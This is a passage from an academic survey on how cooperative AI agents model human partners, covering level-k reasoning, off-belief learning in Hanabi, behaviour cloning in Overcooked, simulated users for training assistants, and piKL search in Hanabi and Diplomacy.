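Depth clearly helped the emulators, and the best of them did about as well as people. The differences would probably be smaller in ordinary play, because Ficici and Pfeffer picked positions in which the emulators would make different offers. More surprisingly, the best emulator earned more than any agent that tried to maximise its own gain. Ficici and Pfeffer attribute this to their model of the responder, which fitted the new group of people less well and led the best-response agents to predict that greedy offers would succeed. The emulator used the same responder model, but it had also learned from people not to make greedy offers. An agent can therefore predict its partner's depth well and still earn less because it optimises against another part of the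 model that is wrong.

A person's behaviour also depends on her beliefs about others, which can be mistaken. Gal and colleagues' human proposers often offered more than they needed to. They may have been generous, or they may have thought that the responder would refuse a smaller offer. *Simultaneously Modeling Humans’ Preferences and their Beliefs about Others’ Preferences* (Ficici and Pfeffer, 2008) showed that a model can in principle separate the two explanations. When offers are so good that the responder is sure to accept, the proposer's beliefs about the responder no longer matter, so the proposer's choices among them reveal her own preferences. Her choices among offers that the responder might refuse then reveal her beliefs.

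When Ficici and Pfeffer fitted this model to the 69 people's games, they found that proposers had slightly wrong beliefs about responders, although the evidence was weak (p = 0.07). A model in which proposers assume that responders want what they want did worse than one in which proposers have no beliefs about the responder (cross-entropy of 4.50 against 4.42). Adding a step of reasoning can thus make a human model worse if the step misrepresents what people believe. Ficici and Pfeffer didn't build an agent from this second model.

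### Avoiding private codes in Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own. Together they try to lay out cards of five colours, each in order from 1 to 5, and the team scores one point per card, up to 25. They may communicate only through a limited supply of hints, each of which points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one number. If they make three wrong plays, they lose all their points.

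Experienced partners read more into a hint than its literal meaning. For example, if they have agreed to point out only playable cards, "this card is green" also means "play it". Agents trained in self-play invent similar codes that nobody else knows. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer et al., 2021) reports that one such agent averaged 24 points with copies of itself and less than 1 with a network trained to imitate human games.

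If level 0 acts at random, its hints have no hidden meaning, so level 1 can use only their literal content, and each higher level adds one layer of interpretation. Level-k reasoning might therefore keep agents from relying on hidden meanings, but the first attempt failed. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) reports that agents trained with k-level reasoning or cognitive hierarchies did not coordinate well with agents from outside their own training.

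Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, found that the order of training caused a large part of the problem. The obvious procedure is to finish training one level and freeze it before training the next. A level-5 agent trained this way scored 22.8 with the level-4 agent it had trained with but only 17.0 with level-4 agents from other training runs, losing all its points in about 20 per cent of those games, because it had learned the quirks of one partner. When Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at once, each agent's partner kept changing during training and so had fewer fixed quirks to learn. The level-5 score with unfamiliar level-4 agents rose to 23.2, and total losses fell below 1 per cent.

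A cognitive hierarchy did somewhat worse than plain level-k, even when Cui and colleagues trained its levels together. They suggest this was because even the highest level expects mostly low-level partners, whose hints are unreliable. A cognitive hierarchy isn't necessarily better for training a teammate, even though it may describe a population better.

Hu and colleagues identified a deeper problem with level 1. A random partner gives hints without hidden meaning, but it also wastes whatever help the agent gives it. They illustrate this with a small game in which Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal with a light bulb without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and earn 1 point. Bob can also earn half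 a point by declining to guess.

Half of self-play agents use the light to signal "cat" and half use it to signal "dog", so with a stranger they are as likely to lose 10 points as to win 10. A level-1 Alice ends the game, because a random Bob would guess badly even after seeing the pet. The sensible choice with a stranger is to remove the barrier and earn 5 points, but Hu and colleagues' cognitive-hierarchy agents didn't find it at higher levels either.

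*Off-belief learning* solves this by treating the past and the future differently. The agent interprets its partner's past actions as if a random player had taken them, but it expects the partner to play as well as the agent itself from now on. If h is what the agent has observed and s is a possible hidden state of the game, the value of action a is

Q(a | h) = Σ_s B₀(s | h) · [R(s, a) + expected future reward if both players follow π₁],

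where R(s, a) is the immediate reward, B₀(s | h) is how likely s would be if level 0 had taken all the past actions, and π₁ is the policy the agent is learning. The agent chooses among actions with the logit formula. In the pet game, it removes the barrier. Level 2 repeats the procedure but interprets past actions as if level 1 had taken them. If the partner passes up a move that looks good, for instance, a level-2 agent infers that the partner knows something that makes it bad.

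Hu and colleagues prove that the level-0 policy and the amount of logit noise fully determine the policy that off-belief learning produces, so separately trained agents should in theory be compatible. The proof covers turn-based games. If two players must choose the same one of two options at the same time, off-belief learning can settle on either option, just as self-play can.

| Agent | Score with itself | Score with a separately trained version | Score with the human clone |
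|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k, one level at a time | 17.0 | 17.2 | 13.0 |
| Level-k, all levels together | 22.3 | 22.1 | 15.9 |
| Best response to all those levels | 23.4 | 23.3 | 16.6 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 13.6 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 16.8 |

The better versions of the two methods perform about equally well with the human clone. Cui and colleagues measured 16.0 for the level-4 off-belief agent, slightly below their own best agent, while Hu and colleagues measured 16.8. Neither method uses human data in training. The clone was built from games recorded on an online platform (208,974 in Cui and colleagues' version). Neither team tested its agents with real people.

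*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) later tested off-belief agents with people. Each of 241 people played four games with each of two AI partners, without knowing which agents they were, and rated both. Off-belief agents of levels 1, 2 and 4 received some of the highest teamwork ratings and did better than two agents that had the best scores with a range of other AI partners.

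One possible reason is that off-belief agents rarely make moves that look senseless. At level 4, they almost never discarded a card they knew was playable, and agents that did so more often got much lower ratings. However, the ratings measure how good a partner seemed, and they correlated only weakly with the pair's score (0.20, leaving out a partner that moved at random). Siu and colleagues also had to leave out agents built from human data, such as the one in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), because their developers had not released them. The experiment therefore supports off-belief learning as a way to train agents to partner with strangers, but it can't show whether using human data would work better.

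### Working out the partner's level during the task

The Hanabi agents use levels only to organise their training, whereas the shared-control system in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* estimates how deeply a particular person reasons. In its model, a level-0 human steers the machine as if the robot were not there. The first robot policy best responds to that human, the next human policy best responds to that robot, and so on.

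During the task, the robot compares the machine's movement with what each human level would have produced. It adds up the errors, giving recent ones more weight, and turns them into a probability for each level. It responds to the whole distribution rather than to the most likely level. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the person is pushing with a force of 2 and a 40 per cent chance that she isn't pushing at all, the robot plans for a force of 1.2. In simulation, this performed better than responding to the most likely level or averaging the robot's stored responses. But no real people took part, and the simulated human was also a mixture of levels, which is the easiest case for such a method.

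A partner may also be trying to work out what the agent will do. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) compares this to two strangers who speak several languages and have to find the best one they share. If both follow the other's lead, they may get stuck with a language that neither speaks well. The paper therefore replaces the random level 0 with agents that each stick to one convention. Each level-1 agent can follow several conventions, but the quality of the best one it can follow varies from agent to agent. The level-2 agent trains with both groups, so it learns to try a better convention first and to give way if its partner doesn't follow.

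Success is measured as the share of the best possible score with each partner. In a repeated matching game where some conventions give higher scores than others, the level-2 agent achieved 75 per cent with adaptable partners, compared with 65 per cent for an agent trained only with fixed partners and 59 per cent for a version of Cui and colleagues' method. When all conventions gave the same score, the level-2 agent's advantage mostly disappeared.

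However, the agent did badly when paired with a copy of itself. In the matching game with unequal payoffs, the pair achieved only 60 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for two copies of the agent based on Cui and colleagues' method. This may be because the agent never trained with a partner that also tries to lead. All of these partners were simulated, so it is unknown whether people would follow the agent's lead or find it stubborn.

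### Neural networks on one-shot games

Matrix games, in which two players each choose once from a table of payoffs, should suit level-k, since behavioural economists have long used them to test it. Wright and Leyton-Brown compared theories on data from many published experiments and favoured models that combine levels with logit choice. In *Deep Learning for Predicting Human Strategic Behavior* (2016), they and Jason Hartford trained a neural network on payoff tables and people's choices. Part of the network could reproduce the steps of level-k reasoning, but the network had to learn from the data which features of a game attract people before they consider the other player. It predicted choices better than the best earlier model, for which experts had designed those features.

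The largest comparison is *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025), which collected over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 computer-generated games, a much wider range than earlier datasets covered. A deep neural network trained on these decisions predicted people's choices more accurately than the leading theories. Some of the theories' errors therefore come from missing regular patterns in people's choices, rather than from randomness in those choices.

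Zhu and colleagues then modified the network into an interpretable model. It indicates that how well people respond to what they expect the other player to do, and how far they reason about that player, depend heavily on the game, especially on how complex its payoffs are. A theory that uses the same noise level and average reasoning depth for every game can't capture this variation.

A made-up example shows how much a fixed parameter can worsen predictions. Suppose that the better action is worth one point more in each of two games, but people choose it 90 per cent of the time in the simple game and 60 per cent of the time in the complicated one. Logit choice fits both games exactly if λ is 2.2 in the first and 0.4 in the second. With a single λ for both, its best prediction is 75 per cent in each, which raises the average cross-entropy from 0.50 to 0.56. A network that reads the payoffs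 can learn the difference between the games, and so will beat the fixed theory even though logit choice is exactly right. Letting λ vary with the game closes the whole gap here, because nothing else is wrong with the theory. With real people, it can recover only the part of the network's lead that comes from changes in noise and depth. Zhu and colleagues' findings suggest that this part is important.

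But a model of this kind needs more than two or three fitted numbers, because it has to learn from many games how the parameters depend on the payoffs. Zhu and colleagues' data also cover only people's first choice in each game, before they have seen how the other player behaves. An agent that works with the same person for an hour has a record of what she has done so far, which these models lack, but it will seldom have thousands of similar tasks to learn how her depth of reasoning changes.

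## Learning the partner's behaviour from data

When a task lasts longer than one move, people's behaviour has many regular features that no theory of fairness or strategic reasoning covers. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, report that people playing a simplified version of the video game Overcooked stood still for 40 to 65 per cent of the time steps, probably because the game runs too fast for them to do something useful at every step. A theorist could add a parameter for this, but only after somebody had noticed it. In behaviour cloning, researchers instead train a network to predict what people did next, and the model can pick up any habit, convention or mistake regular enough to improve the predictions, even if nobody has noticed it.

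A model that copies recorded behaviour also learns which option people pick when they only have to match each other's choice, whereas level-k leaves this for the designer to specify. A flexible clone keeps improving as the data grow, unlike a theory with the wrong form. With enough recordings of a situation, the model with the lowest cross-entropy gives each action a probability equal to how often people take it.

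### From recordings to a training partner

Carroll and colleagues ran the founding experiment for this approach, using their own version of Overcooked. Two cooks on a small grid put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 time steps, pour it into a dish and serve it for 20 points. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, wait, or interact with whatever is in front of her.

The team recorded pairs of people, whom they recruited online, in games of about 1,200 time steps. They dropped games in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone. That left 12 to 17 games for each of five kitchens, and each game gave two recordings, one per cook. They then trained the clone as follows:

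1. The input is the situation at one time step, which 64 numbers describe. Most of them give the cook's distance from something useful, such as her partner, the nearest onion or a pot that is ready.
2. The network turns these numbers into a score z_a for each of the six actions, and turns the scores into probabilities: q(a | s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b).
3. The loss is −log q(a | s) for the action a that the person took. Averaged over all the recorded steps, this is the cross-entropy.
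4. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss. If the network gave "up" a probability of 0.2 and the person went up, the loss is 1.61. The adjustment pushes the score for "up" higher in proportion to the missing 0.8, and pushes every other score lower in proportion to its own probability.

The formula in step 2 looks like logit choice, but the scores don't have to reflect how good an action is. If people regularly do something that loses them points, the network will learn to give that action a high score.

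The finished clone then became the agent's fixed partner for reinforcement learning, and it drew each action from its predicted probabilities. Agents that trained with a competent clone from the start often never learned to cook, because they could earn points by letting the clone do everything. In four of the five kitchens, Carroll and colleagues therefore began with self-play, in which the agent trains with a copy of itself, and gradually replaced the copy with the clone.

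### Testing the agents in five kitchens

| Kitchen | Coordination problem | Two copies of the clone, compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily collide in a tiny space | Mostly similar |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for a different job | Mostly similar |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks must agree on a direction around a narrow loop | Mostly similar |
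| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can make and serve a soup alone | Much worse |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over a counter beats carrying them round | Much worse |

Carroll and colleagues made two clones for each kitchen from separate halves of the recordings. They used one as the agents' training partner and the other as a *proxy human*, which stood in for a real person when they tested the agents.

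They compared an agent trained with the clone against two agents that used no human data. One was trained through self-play. The other was trained through population-based training, in which three agents play with one another and altered copies of the best replace the worst. They also tested the clone itself as the agent. For reference, they trained another agent directly with the proxy human.

The two agents trained without human data scored very well with copies of themselves but far lower with the proxy, where they struggled even to match the clone. The agent trained with the clone did better and came closer to the yardstick. Much of its advantage seemed to come from flexibility. In Asymmetric Advantages, for example, the self-play agent used only the top pot and would wait for its partner to serve the soup while the partner was filling the other pot. The agent trained with the clone used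 whichever pot made sense at the time.

This test favours the clone, because the proxy was the same kind of network and learned from the same kind of recordings. The study with real people is better evidence. Sixty people each played all five kitchens with one of the three trained agents. The type of agent had a significant effect on the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01), and the agent trained with the clone scored significantly higher than both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01). It had the highest score in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other agents in the remaining two. In some cases, it and its human partner scored significantly more than two people playing together.

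However, Carroll and colleagues left out 41 games in which participants did nothing, stopped early or mostly got in the agent's way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = .06). Reviewers also pointed out that the error bars overlapped in most of the kitchens, and that participants may have improved from one kitchen to the next because everyone seemed to play them in the same order. The order can't explain the difference between agents, though, since it was the same for all three.

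The advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the self-play agent's rigid routines, which the proxy couldn't do because it doesn't learn during play. They also consider whether the clone helped only because it was erratic, in which case any sufficiently varied partner would have helped as much. They think this is unlikely because population-based training should also produce robust agents, yet it failed in the same way. But their population had only three members, and later researchers have had more success with agents trained without human data.

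Even good clones sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so Carroll and colleagues made a clone move at random after three steps in the same place. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clone was a very poor model of people, so the agent learned to work with a partner unlike the one it would meet.

The program that had the most trouble was a planner, which searched for the best sequence of actions given a model of its partner. It did well with the proxy human when that model was exact. When it used the training clone as its model instead, the pair often got stuck in loops for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. This was partly due to the model's errors, but Carroll and colleagues had also removed all randomness from both players to keep the search manageable. Once the pair returned to an earlier position, they were therefore bound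 to repeat the same moves, whereas a real person would probably have tried something else.

### How errors compound and how agents exploit them

The εT² bound on compounding errors that Swamy and colleagues cite applies to a clone in a long game. To see where the square comes from, suppose that a clone has a probability ε of making an inhuman mistake at each of T steps. Suppose also that any mistake leads to a situation that the recordings don't cover, and that the clone never recovers. A mistake at step t then spoils that step and every later one, which is T − t + 1 steps. Adding this up over all the steps at which the mistake could happen gives an expected total of at most

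ε · T + ε · (T − 1) + … + ε · 1 = ε · T(T + 1)/2,

which is never more than εT². With ε = 0.001, the exact expectation is about 19 spoiled steps in a game of 200 steps and about 70 in a game of 400. If the clone recovered immediately from every mistake, the numbers would be only 0.2 and 0.4.

This is a worst case, since many mistakes are easy to recover from. For example, a cook who takes one wrong turn can walk back. The clones that kept walking into each other were close to the worst case, and the rule about random moves helped them get unstuck.

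A second problem is that the agent exploits the clone's mistakes, and the effect can be large even when the mistakes are small and random. Suppose the agent compares 100 plans, each of which would really earn 50 points with a person. The clone's errors randomly raise or lower each plan's estimated score, typically by about 5 points. These errors average out to zero, but the agent picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is the one the clone overestimates most, and on average that plan will appear to earn about 62.5 points. In cooperation, as Yang and colleagues note, the agent also has an incentive to seek out situations that two people never create, where the clone has had the least training.

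The most direct remedy is to record people playing with the agent, retrain the clone on those games and then retrain the agent. If the clone's error rate is ε in the situations the new agent creates, it makes only about εT mistakes in a game of T steps. But the retrained agent will behave differently and create new situations, so the process must be repeated, and each round needs additional human players. Carroll and colleagues recommended this approach but did not try it.

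Better features can also help. A clone that receives distances instead of a full map needs fewer recordings, because it can treat "an onion two squares to the left" the same way anywhere in the kitchen. However, someone has to design the features for each task. Yang and colleagues wanted one clone for about ten trillion possible kitchens. Designing features for all of them would have been very hard, so they gave the clone the full map. They trained it on about 32,000 time steps of play, and it delivered no soup in any of five test kitchens.

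They solved this by first training a network in self-play across many kitchens until it cooked well, and then training it to copy people. They reasoned that people play more like experts than like a machine pressing buttons at random. A network that already knows how to cook can use the scarce human data to learn how people fall short of perfect play.

These pretrained clones delivered soups at a rate much closer to the human rate, but their cross-entropy was no better. On the test kitchens it was 1.60 for the plain clone, 1.70 for the pretrained clone, and 1.61 for a pretrained version in which only the last layer could change. Guessing evenly among six actions would give 1.79. The plain clone never finished a soup, and its cross-entropy was low largely because it predicted "wait" too often. A designer who compared the models by cross-entropy alone would still have chosen it.

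Agents trained with the pretrained clones earned the most in almost every test kitchen, though sometimes by slim margins. Agents trained with the plain clone did worse than self-play agents, so a bad enough human model can be worse than treating the partner as a perfect player. But all these tests used simulated humans. The main simulated human planned its moves sensibly but paused half of the time, which is the sort of player that pretraining on good play should suit. Yang and colleagues saw similar results in preliminary tests with two other simulated humans, but they did not test the agents with real people.

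### Centaur, a language model trained on psychology experiments

Pretraining on good play requires a game with a score. Language models are a more general starting point, because they have already learned a lot about human behaviour from text. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, used one to build Centaur, which predicts people's choices in any experiment that can be described in words. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments, containing more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the text before it. This is behaviour cloning, with the transcript describing the situation in which the person chose. They calculated the loss only on the words that recorded people's responses, and added new weights equal to 0.15 per cent of the original model's.

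For participants left out of its training data, Centaur's average cross-entropy was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for cognitive models that specialists designed for the individual tasks. This is roughly equivalent to giving the person's actual choice a probability of 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the cognitive models. Centaur did better than these models in all but one experiment.

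Centaur also predicted people's choices well after some changes to the tasks. One test used a gambling task with three options, whereas the training data had included versions with two options or more than three. Centaur's cross-entropy was 0.42, while the specialised model's was 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 of random guessing. Centaur could also complete experiments by itself, using its own earlier choices as input. In one gambling task it earned an average of 54.1 points, close to the human average of 52.8.

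Critics question how Centaur makes its predictions. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) cite an early test from *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, in which Centaur still predicted much better than the baseline cognitive models after key information was removed from the instructions. Liu and Ding went further, using the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. Centaur still outperformed the specialised models on all four when they deleted the instructions completely, and when they replaced them with an order to press J every time. On two of the tasks, it did so even when its only input was the sequence of people's earlier choices. However, Centaur did significantly better with the original text in every comparison, so it was making some use of the context.

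An agent that works with people can reasonably use patterns in a person's earlier choices, since those patterns may be real habits. This is riskier when the task changes, because people will respond to new rules but a model that mostly continues old patterns may not. The instruction to press J is an extreme test of this, since no participant received it, but it shows that Centaur doesn't follow instructions as a participant would.

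In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) objects that Centaur is a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. This matters a lot to psychologists who want to explain the mind, but less for an agent that only has to predict its partner's next action. A bigger limitation for cooperation is that the experiments mostly study one person at a time, in areas such as memory, gambling and category learning. Binz and colleagues also didn't train an agent to work with Centaur.

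### Simulated users

Developers train and test AI assistants with learned human models called *simulated users*, which generate the human side of a conversation. The simplest way to make one is to prompt an ordinary language model to play a user, which requires no new human data. The other way is to train a model on real users' messages, which is a form of behaviour cloning.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) compared the two in an experiment much like the kitchen one. They started several assistants from the same small language model and varied only the simulated user each one trained with. The cloned user had been trained on WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. AI judges scored the training conversations from 0 to 10, which the table below rescales to 0 to 100. The researchers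 then compared each trained assistant with the untrained version on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. In a separate study, 283 people did writing tasks with two assistants at once and chose the better reply at each turn.

| Simulated user in training | Score with that simulated user | Score with the cloned user | Wins over untrained assistant on WildBench | Wins over untrained assistant with people |
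|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 88.5 | 72.9 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-playing model, real first message | 86.8 | 78.2 | 59.9% | not tested |
| Role-playing model with varied personalities | 83.8 | 80.3 | 61.3% | not tested |
| Clone of real users | 82.5 | 82.5 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

In the first row, the agent clearly exploited its partner's quirks. Training raised this assistant's score with the role-playing user from 68.5 to 88.5, yet people liked it no better than the untrained version. People also chose the assistant trained with the clone over the one trained with the basic role-playing user 57.3 per cent of the time. The scores in the first column can't be used to rank the assistants because they come from different simulated users.

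Suh and colleagues found signs of compounding errors too. In conversations with the cloned user, the gap between an assistant trained with that clone and one trained with a role-playing user grew with each turn. Increasing the clone's base model from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's win rate on WildBench from 67.9 to 75.0 per cent, while using a larger model for the role-playing user brought no significant gain. However, the assistants were small by current standards, and the human study covered only writing.

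In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) directly measured how closely simulated users resemble real ones. They had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a standard test of customer-service agents, and gave the same tasks to 31 simulated users. They scored similarity to real users from 0 to 100, combining conversational style, effects on the agent's success and ratings of the service. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulated user scored 76.0.

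Most simulated users were too easy to deal with. The same customer-service agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulated users. About 29 per cent of people's messages were short, compared with 1 per cent of GPT-4o's, and 15 per cent were polite, compared with 49 per cent of GPT-4o's.

Training a model to act like a user did not solve the problem here. The four specialised models in the comparison scored between 46.9 and 67.2. One of them, UserLM-8B, is a clone of WildChat users, built in much the same way as the one that worked well for Suh and colleagues. It scored 62.0 in the customer-service tasks and sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. Its smaller size may explain part of the difference, but WildChat also contains open-ended requests to a chatbot, not complaints to an airline, and a clone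 that works well for one kind of conversation can do poorly in another.

The accuracy of a simulated user also depends on whom it is meant to represent. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of the retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They sorted the tasks by the agent's success rate with simulated users and compared that rate with its success rate with people. The average gap was 15.1 percentage points for Americans, 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulation underestimated the agent's success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks where it always failed in simulation, but only 39.0 per cent of the time on tasks where it succeeded 60 per cent of the time in simulation.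 On the full set of retail tasks, using a different model to play the user changed the agent's success rate by as much as 9 points.

Newer simulated users behave more like people. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated user on human conversations and on people's own reports of why they sent each message. Training also rewarded the simulated user for 13 realistic kinds of awkward behaviour, such as gradually changing the request or refusing to clarify it. On a test of how well simulated users match human conversations, it scored 94.0, compared with 80.6 for the best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 5.

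Phan and colleagues also report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 82 to 84 per cent of τ-bench tasks when leading general-purpose models played the user, but in only 63.6 per cent when people did. With models built to simulate users, the success rate was within 10.3 points of the rate with people. Zhou and colleagues also measured 63.6 per cent with people, but their agent was the older GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that result, some of the gap between simulated and human users may come from the better agent and not from unrealistic simulations.

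The evidence that better simulated users produce better agents is still mostly indirect. Agents trained with MIMESIS scored an average of 29.5 across eight environments, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. They also did better with all nine of the other users that Phan and colleagues tried, but these were all simulated. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) likewise reports gains for assistants trained with its simulated users, but measures them on the WildBench benchmark rather than with people. An experiment by Suh and colleagues gives some reason to trust such results, because the assistant that did best with unfamiliar simulated users was also the one that people preferred. However, the experiment compared only two trained assistants on one kind of task.

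## Combining human data with an assumption of purpose

A person playing Overcooked has habits, but also wants to deliver soup. A cloned network captures that goal only as far as it shows in the recordings, while a theory of what the player wants leaves out most of the habits. Several research groups therefore build *combined models*, which start from recorded behaviour and add the assumption that people pursue a goal. This assumption is much more general than inequity aversion or level-k, because it leaves open how people feel about fairness and how far they think about each other. Designers still have to specify the goal, and they usually use the game's score.

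In games that require planning, a model trained to copy human moves can play worse than the people it copies. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Maia, a family of neural networks that copy human chess moves. The strongest version learned from players rated 1900 to 1999 on Lichess, but it plays below their level except in very fast games, where people have little time to plan. The human games used to train a Hanabi clone averaged 15.9 points, but two copies of the clone averaged only 8.8 when they drew each move from the predicted probabilities. They copied bad moves from the data and sometimes drew moves with a low predicted probability.

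### How piKL weighs habit against reward

Jacob and colleagues' method, piKL, starts from a cloned policy called the *anchor*. A planner estimates Q(a), the expected reward from each action a, and piKL then finds the policy π that maximises

Σ_a π(a) · Q(a) − λ · Σ_a π(a) · log(π(a) / anchor(a)).

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the "KL" in the name), which is zero when π equals the anchor and grows as π moves away from it. The weight λ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.

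At the best π, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't raise the total, so an extra bit of probability must be worth the same on every action. Differentiating the objective with respect to π(a) gives that worth, and setting it equal to a constant c gives

Q(a) − λ · log(π(a) / anchor(a)) − λ = c.

Solving for π(a) gives anchor(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), multiplied by a factor that is the same for every action. The probabilities must add up to one, which fixes that factor:

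P(a) = anchor(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) / Σ_b anchor(b) · exp(Q(b)/λ).

If the anchor gives every action the same probability, this is logit choice with β = 1/λ. (λ therefore works the opposite way round from the logit parameter that earlier examples called λ. Here, a large λ means that reward matters less.)

Suppose people choose an action worth 1 point 80 per cent of the time and an action worth 2 points 20 per cent of the time. With λ = 1, the first action gets a weight of 0.8 · e¹ = 2.17 and the second 0.2 · e² = 1.48, so the second action's probability is 1.48 / 3.65, or about 0.40.

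| λ | Probability of the second action |
|---|---|
| Infinite (the clone) | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Close to 0 (reward only) | almost 1 |

When two actions are equally valuable, the reward terms cancel and the clone alone determines their relative probabilities. This keeps an agent to human conventions even where other conventions would score just as well. An action that people almost never take stays rare unless it is much better. If the clone gives it a probability of 0.001, it has to be worth about 6.9 points more than the alternative before piKL, with λ = 1, assigns the two equal probability.

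### Prediction and strength in four games

Jacob and colleagues tested whether planning of this kind makes a clone stronger without making it less human-like. In chess and Go, they used a standard tree search that favours moves to which the clone assigns high probability, which has roughly the same effect as piKL's penalty. At the best of five settings, the search raised the share of human moves predicted correctly from 51.1 to 51.3 per cent for chess players rated around 1100, from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent for those rated around 1900, and from 57.8 to 58.5 per cent for professional Go players. These gains are small but well outside the margin of error. The clone with search won more than 85 per cent of its games against the clone alone.

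Adding a reward term to a clone should improve its predictions only slightly. If the clone already gave each action exactly the probability with which people take it, the reward term could only make its predictions worse. piKL can therefore improve on a clone only where the clone fails to match people, most likely in planning. The chess results fit this, since the gain was largest for the strongest players, who probably plan the most.

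In Hanabi, the planner samples cards it might be holding, tries each legal move, and lets the clone play out the rest of the game. The table shows how often the planner predicted the human move and the average score when two copies of it played together.

| λ | Human moves predicted | Score of two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (the clone) | 63.6% | 8.8 |
| 10 | about the same | 15.2 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 |
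| 1 | 60.2% | 22.6 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 |
| 0 (reward only) | 25.3% | 20.2 |

At λ = 10, the score rises by more than six points with no loss of accuracy. Removing the human anchor altogether lowers the score, because each copy plans as if its partner were the clone, which is a reasonable approximation only while the anchor keeps both copies close to the clone.

Jacob and colleagues also tested piKL in Diplomacy, where seven players compete for territory and need one another's support to gain it. They used the *no-press* version, in which players can't talk and can signal their intentions only through their moves. Everyone moves at once, so the value of a move depends on what the others are about to do. piKL therefore repeats its calculation many times against moves sampled from the other players' current policies. With λ = 0.1, it predicted human moves as well as the clone did and scored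 about 1.4 times as much in games against six clones. The same λ pulls piKL strongly towards the clone in Diplomacy but very weakly in Hanabi, because Diplomacy scores lie between 0 and 1 while Hanabi scores go up to 25.

None of these tests involved playing with people. They show that a policy can be both strong and human-like, which makes it a promising human model, but they do not yet show that an agent built on it is a good partner.

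### A range of players in Diplomacy

Some people play almost entirely by habit and others calculate carefully, so a single λ can't describe them all. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes an agent, Diplodocus, that treats each value of λ as a type of player. When it plans a move, it assumes that the other players' λ is equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. After the opening turn, its own λ is 0.0001, so it mostly pursues reward while still expecting human habits from the others.

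Separating the agent's own λ from the others' λ also shows how piKL relates to older methods. If the others' λ is very large and the agent's own is zero, the agent plays a best response to a clone of human play, as in Carroll and colleagues' kitchen experiments. If everyone's λ is zero, the human anchor has no effect and only self-play remains.

The researchers trained two versions of Diplodocus by self-play, using this kind of planning throughout. They then ran 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people didn't know which player was the agent. With seven players, an equal share of the score would be 14.3 per cent.

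| Agent | Average score | Rank among players with at least five games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, more human-like training | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus, less human-like training | 26% | 3 |
| Best response to a clone | 23% | 6 |
| Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

Human data clearly helped, since the agent trained without it scored slightly below an equal share. The evidence that piKL beats an ordinary best response to a clone is weaker. Each agent played only 50 games, the standard errors are about 4 percentage points, and the researchers say the tournament doesn't settle the question. The gap was much wider in games among AI agents (28 to 29 per cent against 18), but many of those opponents were built from human data by the same research group.

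Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. Scoring in Diplomacy rewards gaining territory at other players' expense, so a high score alone doesn't show that an agent is a good ally.

### Three uses of piKL in Hanabi

Hanabi is a purer test of cooperation, because the players share one score. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* describes piKL3, which uses the method at three stages:

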